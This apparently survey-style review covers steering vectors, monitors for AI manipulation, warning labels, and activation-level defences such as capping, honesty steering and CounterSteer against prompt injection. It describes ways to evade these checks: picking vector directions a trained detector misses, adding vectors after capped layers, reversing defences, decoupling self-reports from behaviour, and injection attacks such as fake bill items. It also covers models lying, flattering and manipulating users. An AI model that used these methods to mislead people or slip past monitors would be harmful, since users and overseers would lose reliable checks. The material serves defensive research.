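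Models detect steering much better when they are trained to do so. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models on steering vectors for 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new concepts. The best model detected 95.5% of the vectors and named the right concept 71.2% of the time. None of the models reported a vector when there was none.

The researchers then tested whether noticing a vector helped a model resist it. They asked factual questions while adding vectors that pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer:

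| Model | Vectors detected, before training | After | Gave the targeted wrong answer, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

All five models became easier to steer after training, which rewarded them for reporting the vector. A model can do that without removing the vector's effect on its answer. In Gemma 2, the later layers gradually rotated the changes caused by different vectors towards one shared direction, which the model used to report that it had detected something. This process does not subtract the original vector, so the vector can still influence the answer.

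The training also raised Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%, even without a steering vector. Part of the increase in wrong answers comes from how they were counted. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen model's answers were incoherent, so they didn't count as the targeted wrong answer. The trained model stayed fluent and often gave that answer.

Some vectors are harder to detect than others. If ordinary activations vary along the steering vector v with a standard deviation of s, and nothing else is correlated with that variation, the theory in *Steering Awareness* reduces to

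detectability = a × (length of v) / s

A push of 1.2 is easy to notice where s is 0.3, but not where s is 1.2. Warmth varies a lot between ordinary replies, so a warmth vector may be harder to detect than one for an out-of-place concept. Detection also depends on the vector's direction. Gemma 2 detected 91% of vectors taken from logistic-regression probes, which pointed in nearly the same direction as the ones it had trained on. It detected only 1% of vectors from another standard method, which pointed in different directions, so an attacker who knew about the training could choose a vector to avoid detection.

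### Why these tests don't cover text

Input steering shifts a model's activations through text, without an injected vector. Even if a sad message moves the activations a long way, a model trained to detect injections should still answer "no". High accuracy on injected vectors is therefore weak evidence that a model would notice that a document had changed its state. Text can also confuse the trained models. When the system prompt suggested one concept and the vector represented another, Gemma 2 named the injected concept 70% of the time.

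*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models can tell a steering vector from a prompt. Earlier experiments had compared only normal runs with steered ones, so a model could do well by noticing that something was unusual. The researchers added a third condition, in which a prompt pushed the model towards a concept without any vector. Four open models often reported an injected vector in this condition, even after the researchers told them to distinguish vectors from prompts.

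A general signal that something is unusual could help against input steering, but a role-play or a message from a grieving user might also trigger it, so false alarms could be common.

A small model may correctly answer "yes" when asked whether a vector was added to its internal representations without having detected the vector. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that adding a vector to Llama 3.1 8B made it more likely to say yes to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater. This bias fully explained the model's apparent ability to detect added vectors.

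Macar and colleagues argue that this isn't the whole explanation in Gemma 3 27B. They took pairs of concepts that the model could detect and steered it with the difference between the two concepts' vectors, first in one direction and then in the opposite one. For 23% of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times. If the vector worked only by pushing the model along a line from "no" to "yes", reversing it should have made "yes" less likely.

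### Asking the model how it behaves

A company could also ask a model about its behaviour, such as whether it pressures people. The answer is useful only if the model's self-description changes when its behaviour does. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether this happens for willingness to take risks.

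The researchers had four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters play two games and, separately, fill in two questionnaires about personality and risk. In one game, each pump of a balloon earns more but may burst it. In the other, the player turns over cards that can bring gains or losses. The researchers added the same vector at the same strength in the games and the questionnaires, and counted an effect only if it was well outside the range that random vectors produced.

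| Source of the vector | Effect on play | Effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people or personalities | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 tests | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

A vector could make a model describe itself as a risk-taker without changing how it played, or change its play without affecting its self-description. Vectors derived from instructions seemed to affect both, but mostly because of cues in the wording, such as "as many cards as possible". After the researchers removed such cues from these vectors, only 32% of their effect on play remained.

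The vectors that changed play were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-description. This let the researchers combine a behaviour vector B with a self-description vector S:

v = (1 − β)·B − β·S

where β sets how much of the combination comes from S. They rescaled the result to a standard length before adding it. The minus sign pushes the self-description the opposite way from the behaviour, and this worked in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A company could in principle use such a vector to make a model take more risks while describing itself as cautious.

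Kocielnik and colleagues call self-report a "weak tamper-prone signal" of behaviour. Their evidence covers one trait, single decisions and fairly small models. A model's self-reports about flattery or pressure could be more reliable, but a company would need to check them against the model's replies before trusting them.

### Monitors that read only the text

Text monitors don't need access to activations, so users, journalists and regulators can run them too. Srivastav and colleagues tested how well language models detect ten kinds of hidden intention in replies, including false authority, covert advertising and emotional manipulation. They used instructions to make two small models write manipulative replies in half of the 4,000 test cases, so the correct answer for each case was known.

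The table gives the results when judges had to say whether a reply was manipulative in any way, without a list of the ten kinds of manipulation. The last column applies the earlier formula, assuming that 1 in 1,000 replies is manipulative.

| Judge | False alarms | Manipulation missed | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 66% | 2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 20% | 0.4% |
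| GPT-5.4 | 10% | 27% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 3% | 52% | 1.6% |

The judges did better when the researchers told them which kind of manipulation to look for. GPT-4.1 then had a miss rate of 12% and a false alarm rate of 10%. An auditor can use this approach only if they already suspect a particular kind of manipulation, such as covert advertising. Simpler classifiers did very badly when a manipulation appeared in a new context.

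Some of the false alarms may have been reasonable, because a reply meant to show one kind of manipulation could also contain another. But the manipulation was deliberately obvious and confined to a single reply, so real cases could be harder to detect. The judges are no longer the strongest models available. Newer models may do better, though GPT-5.4 missed more cases than GPT-4.1 did while raising fewer false alarms.

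Srivastav and colleagues conclude that bans on manipulative AI, such as the EU's, will be hard to enforce with current detection methods. That is convincing if a regulator has to identify individual manipulative replies, but a noisy judge can still help to compare whole models. Suppose one model never manipulates and another does so in 10% of replies. A judge with GPT-5.4's error rates would flag 10% of the first model's replies and

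0.10 × 73% + 0.90 × 10% ≈ 16%

of the second's. With 1,000 replies from each, this difference is about four times its standard error. The regulator would then have good evidence that the models behave differently, without knowing which of the flagged replies were manipulative. The method needs a suitable comparison model, and it would take millions of replies to detect manipulation in 1 reply out of 1,000.

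### Labels that warn users

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested whether people resist manipulation better when an interface points it out. Their system, DISARM, labels manipulative replies during a conversation. It uses 17 tactics from PUPPET, a classification introduced in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), and groups them as emotional, cognitive or social pressure.

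After the chatbot's third reply, the user sees a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, along with the kind of pressure used in the latest reply. From then on, a small tag appears under each manipulative reply. Clicking "Scan" highlights the relevant phrase and shows the tactic's name, how it works and which hidden aim it may serve. A summary styled like a nutrition label shows how many replies used such tactics.

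In interviews with 12 people who tried an early version, the tags and scans were popular, but hardly anyone used a detailed panel that stayed open beside the chat. The researchers replaced the panel with the summary, which users can open when they want.

They then had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. About half of the participants saw the labels. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true they thought a relevant statement was on a scale from 0 to 100.

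| | No labels | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's aim (0 to 100) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Trust in the chatbot's good intentions (1 to 7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| How biased the advice seemed (1 to 7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |

The labels reduced the shift in belief by 78%. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% interval 7.9 to 16.3). People who saw the labels also rated the chatbot as less reliable and less ethical, and were less inclined to act on its advice.

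Most users didn't confront the chatbot. They showed no resistance in 40.5% of their messages and challenged its motives in only 4.6%. Those who resisted more tended to change their beliefs less, but they may have been harder to persuade anyway.

The study can't show whether labels help people tell good advice from bad, because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot. The opening notice alone might have made people distrust everything the chatbot wrote. If so, labels would also make people reject good advice from an honest chatbot that triggered a false alarm. A better trial would include honest chatbots and labels with realistic errors, then compare how often people accept good and bad advice.

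The labels were also more accurate than those a real monitor could be relied on to produce. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan naming the tactic and hidden aim it would use, and DISARM took its labels from that plan. When Smith and colleagues tried labelling replies from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a language model's labels barely matched theirs (0.01 to 0.11). A steered model may not write a plan, so the labels would have to come from a probe or a text classifier, and most positive labels could be wrong if manipulation is rare.

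## Can a model's representations be held in a safe range?

If most of a monitor's alarms are false, warning users every time would do harm. A company could instead automatically correct the model's activations whenever they leave a normal range, so that a false alarm would only slightly change one reply. Researchers have tested several such corrections, as well as a method that retrains part of the model. They measured how the corrections change what models write, but not whether people then believe or trust a model any differently.

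### A minimum on the Assistant Axis

Activation capping is a correction for persona drift. Lu and colleagues introduced it along with the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates a model's usual character from others it can play. The method sets a minimum, τ, for the projection on the axis and raises any activation that falls below it:

h′ = h − v · min(p − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to a length of 1, and p is the projection of h on it. If p is above τ, the smaller of p − τ and 0 is 0, so h doesn't change. If p is below τ, the rule adds enough of v to h to raise p to τ. Drift lowers the projection, so "capping" here means setting a floor. Replacing min with max would set a ceiling, which a company could use to keep a model from becoming too warm.

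As an invented example, let v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 5. A model that has drifted produces the activation (2, 1). Its projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which is 3 too low, so the rule adds 3v:

(2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4)

The new projection is 3.8 × 0.6 + 3.4 × 0.8 = 5. The table compares capping with adding 3v to every activation:

| | Before | After capping | After always adding 3v |
|---|---|---|---|
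| Reply that has drifted | (2, 1), projection 2 | (3.8, 3.4), projection 5 | (3.8, 3.4), projection 5 |
| Ordinary coding reply | (6, 3), projection 6 | (6, 3), projection 6 | (7.8, 5.4), projection 9 |

Capping and constant steering have the same effect on the reply that has drifted, but constant steering also changes a coding reply that needed no correction. Anthropic prefers capping because steering a model towards the assistant all the time could hurt its abilities. But capping doesn't correct dishonesty that a prompt has caused along a direction at right angles to the axis.

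To choose the minimum, τ, Lu and colleagues recorded projections for 912,000 samples in which the models acted as themselves or as other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between preventing harmful replies and preserving ability. The 25th percentile is also close to the assistant's average projection. Roughly half of the assistant's ordinary activations therefore probably lie below the minimum, which means capping adjusts many normal replies, if only slightly. Anthropic describes the method as a light touch that leaves most behaviour alone, which seems to slightly understate how often it intervenes.

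Capping a single layer had little useful effect, presumably because later layers can move the activation back. The researchers also tried capping blocks of neighbouring layers at different depths. The best blocks were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The paper tests capping on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play a harmful character and then ask for something harmful. Without capping, 65% to 89% of these prompts drew harmful replies, depending on the model, while the same requests without a character did so at most 4.5% of the time. Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% according to the paper, or by roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary. Even with a 60% cut, at least a quarter of the prompts would still have drawn harmful replies.

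This did not measurably lower scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. The researchers included emotional intelligence because they suspected capping might weaken such "soft skills". However, they chose the layers and the minimum using the same prompts and tests, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

### Replaying conversations that went wrong

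Capping made Qwen hedge again with the user who believed they had discovered a new kind of AI mind. Lu and colleagues also replayed two conversations with users in distress.

In one example, a simulated user was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. Without capping, Qwen presented itself as the one companion who would always listen, supported the user's plan to cut off other people and missed a possible reference to suicide. With capping, it was still supportive but encouraged the user to connect with others. In the other example, uncapped Llama claimed a special bond with a user and endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. The capped version treated the same message as a sign of serious distress.

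These replies matter for misplaced trust because the uncapped models encouraged people to rely only on them. But the evidence is three conversations, all with simulated users. The user's messages were also fixed in the replays, so they still responded to the uncapped replies instead of the capped ones. A real person who got measured advice early on might have calmed down or left for a more flattering chatbot. Lu and colleagues say the replayed conversations still flowed reasonably well, and they don't claim the capped replies were the best way to help someone at risk.

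Capping can't help when the problem is the assistant's usual behavior. An assistant can praise poor work or agree with a wrong answer without drifting into another character. The researchers didn't test whether capping reduces ordinary sycophancy.

### Correcting dishonest tokens

A company that rents a model from a host may use the system prompt to instruct the model to deceive customers. An honest host could correct the model's activations regardless of the prompt. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested such a correction on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*.

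The researchers wrote 50 training scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. They used two system prompts, one telling the model to report truthfully and the other telling it to deflect. Replies that left out the mistake counted as dishonest. The researchers then trained a probe to separate the activations of honest and dishonest replies, which gave them an honesty direction and a threshold, m.

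While the model runs, the program leaves tokens above the threshold alone and corrects those below it in one of two ways:

target method: new p = s

mirror method: new p = 2m − p

The target s is at or above the average for honest replies. The mirror formula gives the move at full strength, and a multiplier can make the move smaller or larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that m = 0 and s = 3. The target method moves a clearly dishonest token from −2 to 3, while the mirror method moves it to 2. The target method also moves a token at −0.1 to 3, but the mirror method moves it only to 0.1.

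This difference affects how much each method harms the model's general ability. In Llama, many neutral tokens, such as those from exam questions, lay near or below the honesty threshold. The target method reduced Llama's general ability, while the mirror method preserved it best. Adding the same vector to every token did the most damage and also made models repeat themselves more in long conversations.

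The results for Llama were:

| Test | No correction | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score on MASK, where prompts instruct models to deceive | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| The same test, after fine-tuning on risky financial data | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Games of *Among Us* won by the crew when the researchers steered only the impostors | 49% | 95% | 80% |

In *Among Us*, impostors win by lying to the rest of the crew, so making them more honest helped the crew, as expected. The fine-tuning result is more important for a host. The honesty vector taken from the original model still worked after fine-tuning had made that model less honest, so a host could keep a vector from a version it trusts and apply it to later ones.

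This correction comes closer than the others in this section to addressing a chatbot with a hidden goal, but the tests measured lying, and a model can also mislead people with true examples. Herbster and colleagues leave sycophancy to future work.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Models often obey instructions planted in the web pages and emails they read. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting a vector from the model's representation of every token that comes from a retrieved document or other tool output. The correction is always on, so it doesn't rely on a detector that an attacker could fool.

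To find the vector, Russinovich compared activations from cases where a model followed a planted instruction with cases where it resisted one. Many directions could tell the two apart. He kept a direction only if subtracting it made the model follow fewer planted instructions without making it stop working, and he also checked that adding it had the opposite effect. (Gemma couldn't take the second test because it already followed every planted instruction.) The edit has two steps:

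u = h − a·v

h′ = u × (length of h / length of u)

The second step restores the activation's original length, so the edit changes only the activation's direction. The method doesn't directly change tokens in the user's message or the model's reply.

Russinovich tested five open models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents do office-style tasks while reading documents with planted instructions:

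| Model | Attacks that worked, no correction | With CounterSteer | Ordinary performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The edit takes almost no extra time or memory, but it can make a model worse at using what it reads. When Russinovich placed test questions inside the corrected text, gpt-oss-20b's score fell by 10.8 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and by 15.2 on following instructions, while its mathematics score didn't change. Two random vectors of the same size reduced ordinary performance more than the real one did. Much of the loss therefore comes from disturbing the activations at all, and a better direction would not remove that part.

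He also compared CounterSteer with defences that act only when a detector goes off. PromptGuard-2 and PIGuard are classifiers that remove suspicious text. AGRI uses a probe on the model's activations and, when the probe goes off, writes the opening of the model's reasoning for it. The "kept" columns show ordinary performance relative to the unprotected model:

| Defence | gpt-oss-20b: attacks that worked | Kept | Qwen3-30B: attacks that worked | Kept |
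|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% | 48.9% | 100% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5% | 100% | 22.8% | 100% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 58.2% | 0.6% | 62.7% |
| AGRI | 6.2% | 78.0% | 10.0% | 100% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% | 7.2% | 94.1% |

(The figures for gpt-oss-20b come from separate runs, so they differ slightly from those in the previous table.)

No defence is best at both stopping attacks and preserving performance on ordinary tasks. PIGuard stops nearly all attacks but removes so much harmless text that the agent fails at many ordinary tasks. PromptGuard-2 doesn't reduce performance on ordinary tasks, but it misses many attacks. CounterSteer slightly reduces performance on every document instead of reducing it sharply after each false alarm. Whether that is preferable depends on how accurate the detector is and how rare attacks are.

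Russinovich did not test CounterSteer on persuasion, and it may not help much there, because a document can mislead a model without giving it any instruction. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the user tells the agent to pay what a document lists, the most effective attack was a fake item on a bill. A planted article with false statistics would presumably work the same way.

### Retraining a small set of neurons

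A developer can change the weights once instead of correcting activations every time the model runs. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues tried this in *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) to reduce sycophancy in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They trained a probe on sparse autoencoder features to recognise sycophantic replies, then traced its largest weights back to about 3% of the model's MLP neurons. They retrained only those neurons, using examples in which a user holds a false belief and the model answers correctly anyway.

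Lower scores are better in every row:

| Measure | 2B before | 2B after | 9B before | 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the user's view on language research | 91.3% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 83.4% |
| Prefers the user's view on philosophy | 90.4% | 50.2% | 98.7% | 60.8% |
| Prefers the user's view on politics | 50.2% | 79.6% | 74.2% | 86.1% |
| Shifts its position to match the user's | 4.39 | 2.68 | 4.25 | 1.80 |
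| Accepts delusional statements | 2.90 | 3.30 | 3.00 | 3.43 |

The paper's text lists politics among the areas where sycophancy fell, but its tables show that political sycophancy rose in both models. Both models also became more likely to accept delusional statements, which may be the most dangerous kind of agreement in the tables.

Even the improvements are hard to interpret. A model that guessed between two answers would also score 50%. The paper reports no tests of general ability, which could show whether the smaller model had become more independent or just worse at the task. The researchers warn that retraining so few neurons can easily go too far and make a model forget other things. They also tested only single replies, whereas users often change a model's answer by pressing it over several messages.

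### When the direction is wrong

A correction works only if the chosen direction controls the behaviour and little else. Russinovich found a direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones very well, but steering along it left the success rate at 30%. The direction apparently reflected the model's decision without causing it. A team that didn't test whether steering changed the behaviour could have deployed a correction that did nothing.

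Sycophancy may not depend on a single direction that a correction could remove. Across eight models, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) finds no usable direction for giving in to a user in those with fewer than 7 billion parameters. In larger models that had one, deleting it reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter.

A correction can also remove agreement that the model should keep. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) told Llama 3 8B both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. If the model agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, it was probably just agreeing with the user. Buchan then added a vector equal to the average activation before disagreement minus the average before agreement.

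On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, agreement fell from 93% to 9%. But agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by a fifth, to 72%. A test that presented only false claims would not have shown this second drop. It would also have shown no benefit, because the model already rejected the false versions of these facts more than 94% of the time.

This side effect seems to depend on how researchers build the vector. Buchan's vector combined agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues separated the two and avoided the problem. But even a vector that preserves agreement with facts may make a model ignore useful corrections. When Shapira and colleagues used prompts and steering to make models defer less to users, the models also became less willing to accept answers from reliable sources. The two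 effects correlated at 0.87 in commercial models, where the researchers used only prompts, and at 0.90 in open ones.

Filtering the text a model reads may be more dependable than correcting its activations. Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, studied assistants that store what users tell them, including users' mistaken beliefs. They had a separate model decide whether to keep, drop or rewrite each memory, for example by adding a note that it records a belief and not a fact. This reduced sycophancy on factual questions in all four models they tested. The filter still helped when they used a vector to push the models towards sycophancy.

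With the filter on, subtracting the vector lowered Llama 3.1 8B's sycophancy rate only from 35.8% to 31.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across 600 comparisons covering different models, tasks, strengths and judges, no reduction remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The comparisons used small samples, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. Deleting every memory reduced sycophancy most, but it left Llama with an average accuracy of 13.5%, compared with 44.0% with the filter.

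### Who controls the correction

Like monitors, these corrections protect users only if the host is honest. A dishonest host can leave out a correction or add its own vector after the last corrected layer. In Qwen, for example, capping ends at layer 53, so it would not affect a vector added at layer 54.

A dishonest host can also reverse the correction. When Russinovich added CounterSteer's vector to Llama 3.1 8B instead of subtracting it, the success rate of planted instructions rose from 13.5% to 55.8%. An honesty vector could presumably make a model less honest in the same way, so publishing a defence may give others a tool for manipulation.

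A steering vector obtained from someone else can carry a hidden second effect. In tests from *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi et al., 2026), removing a protected component from the vector eliminated about 82% of that effect.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

Lu and colleagues tested capping on prompts that weren't adapted to get around it. An attacker who knew about capping could look for a harmful character close to the assistant end of the axis, such as a calm financial adviser with a hidden interest. Herbster and colleagues also used fixed prompts.

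CounterSteer has undergone much harder tests. In one, a program rewrote each planted instruction up to six times, based on whether the protected agent obeyed. The attack succeeded 67% of the time against unprotected gpt-oss-20b and 17.5% of the time with CounterSteer. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 73% and 18.8%. AGRI did slightly better than CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b, reducing the success rate to 14.3%, while PromptGuard-2 offered almost no protection. Even attackers who had the exact vector succeeded in only 2 of 52 attempts.

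CounterSteer did much worse when the attacker wanted to change a detail of an action the user had requested, such as the recipient of an email. After trying 24 wordings for each case, the attacker succeeded in 13 of 18 cases, often with bland text that looked like a routine correction. The defence still reduced the success rate per attempt from 71% to 30%.

The correction may come too early to stop these attacks. Probes on the planted text could barely predict whether the model would use the false detail (an AUROC of 0.53), while probes at the point where the model wrote that detail did much better (0.82 to 0.90). Before writing it, the model had often quoted the planted sentence in its own reasoning and then adopted it. Subtracting a vector while the model wrote didn't help either. A misleading claim in a document might influence a model's advice in the same way, by becoming part of its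 reasoning, in which case correcting the document's tokens would not be enough.

### Removing manipulation without removing warmth

The capping rule could easily be adapted to limit warmth, but the limit would also affect a kind reply to someone whose dog has died. It could also deprive users of the small improvement in mood that Kirk and colleagues measured, or make replies harsher, as subtracting Sofroniew and colleagues' "loving" vector did.

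Raising warmth can also be a defence. Herbster and colleagues used the same methods against system prompts that told a model to dismiss distressed users. A judge model scored the corrected replies at about 71 to 78 out of 100 for compassion, and the replies remained mostly coherent. But the researchers didn't measure whether the replies were more sycophantic. The warmth vectors in the other two studies did increase sycophancy, so a host that corrected a cold chatbot by raising warmth might also make it agree with users' mistakes.

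Researchers could test whether a ceiling on sycophantic agreement alone would avoid this trade-off by giving people right and wrong answers from a model with no correction, one with a ceiling on warmth and one with a ceiling on sycophantic agreement. The best correction would lead people to accept fewer wrong answers without accepting fewer right ones.

Some manipulation may leave no distinctive pattern in a model's activations. Whether a recommendation is manipulative can depend on who pays for it and what the customer knows, and those facts may never appear in the conversation.

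### Comparing the defences

None of these defences stops a host from adding its own manipulative vector. Most are corrections for text, and the check on third-party vectors helps only a host that wants to use them honestly.

| Defence | Route covered | Evidence on persuasion or trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation capping | Input steering through role-play prompts and conversations that cause drift | Three replayed conversations with simulated users | No loss on four ability tests, but those tests also guided the choice of settings |
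| Honesty steering | Input steering through deceptive system prompts; also harmful fine-tuning | Less lying on honesty tests and in a game between models; no human participants | The target method reduced Llama's general ability; the mirror method preserved it best |
| CounterSteer | Input steering through instructions hidden in documents | None | Up to 7% of ordinary performance in the main tests, and more when the model reasons about corrected text |
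| Retraining selected neurons | Input steering through users' stated views | Mixed sycophancy scores; no human participants | General ability not measured; agreement on politics and with delusions rose |
| Subtracting a sycophancy vector | Input steering through users' opinions and stored memories | Large reductions on matters of taste, little or none with stored memories; no human participants | Less agreement with true statements and less willingness to accept good corrections |
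| Filtering stored memories | Input steering through users' earlier messages | Less sycophancy on factual questions; no human participants | An extra model call to classify the memories |
| Checking third-party vectors | Vector steering by an honest host | None | The host must know which component to protect |
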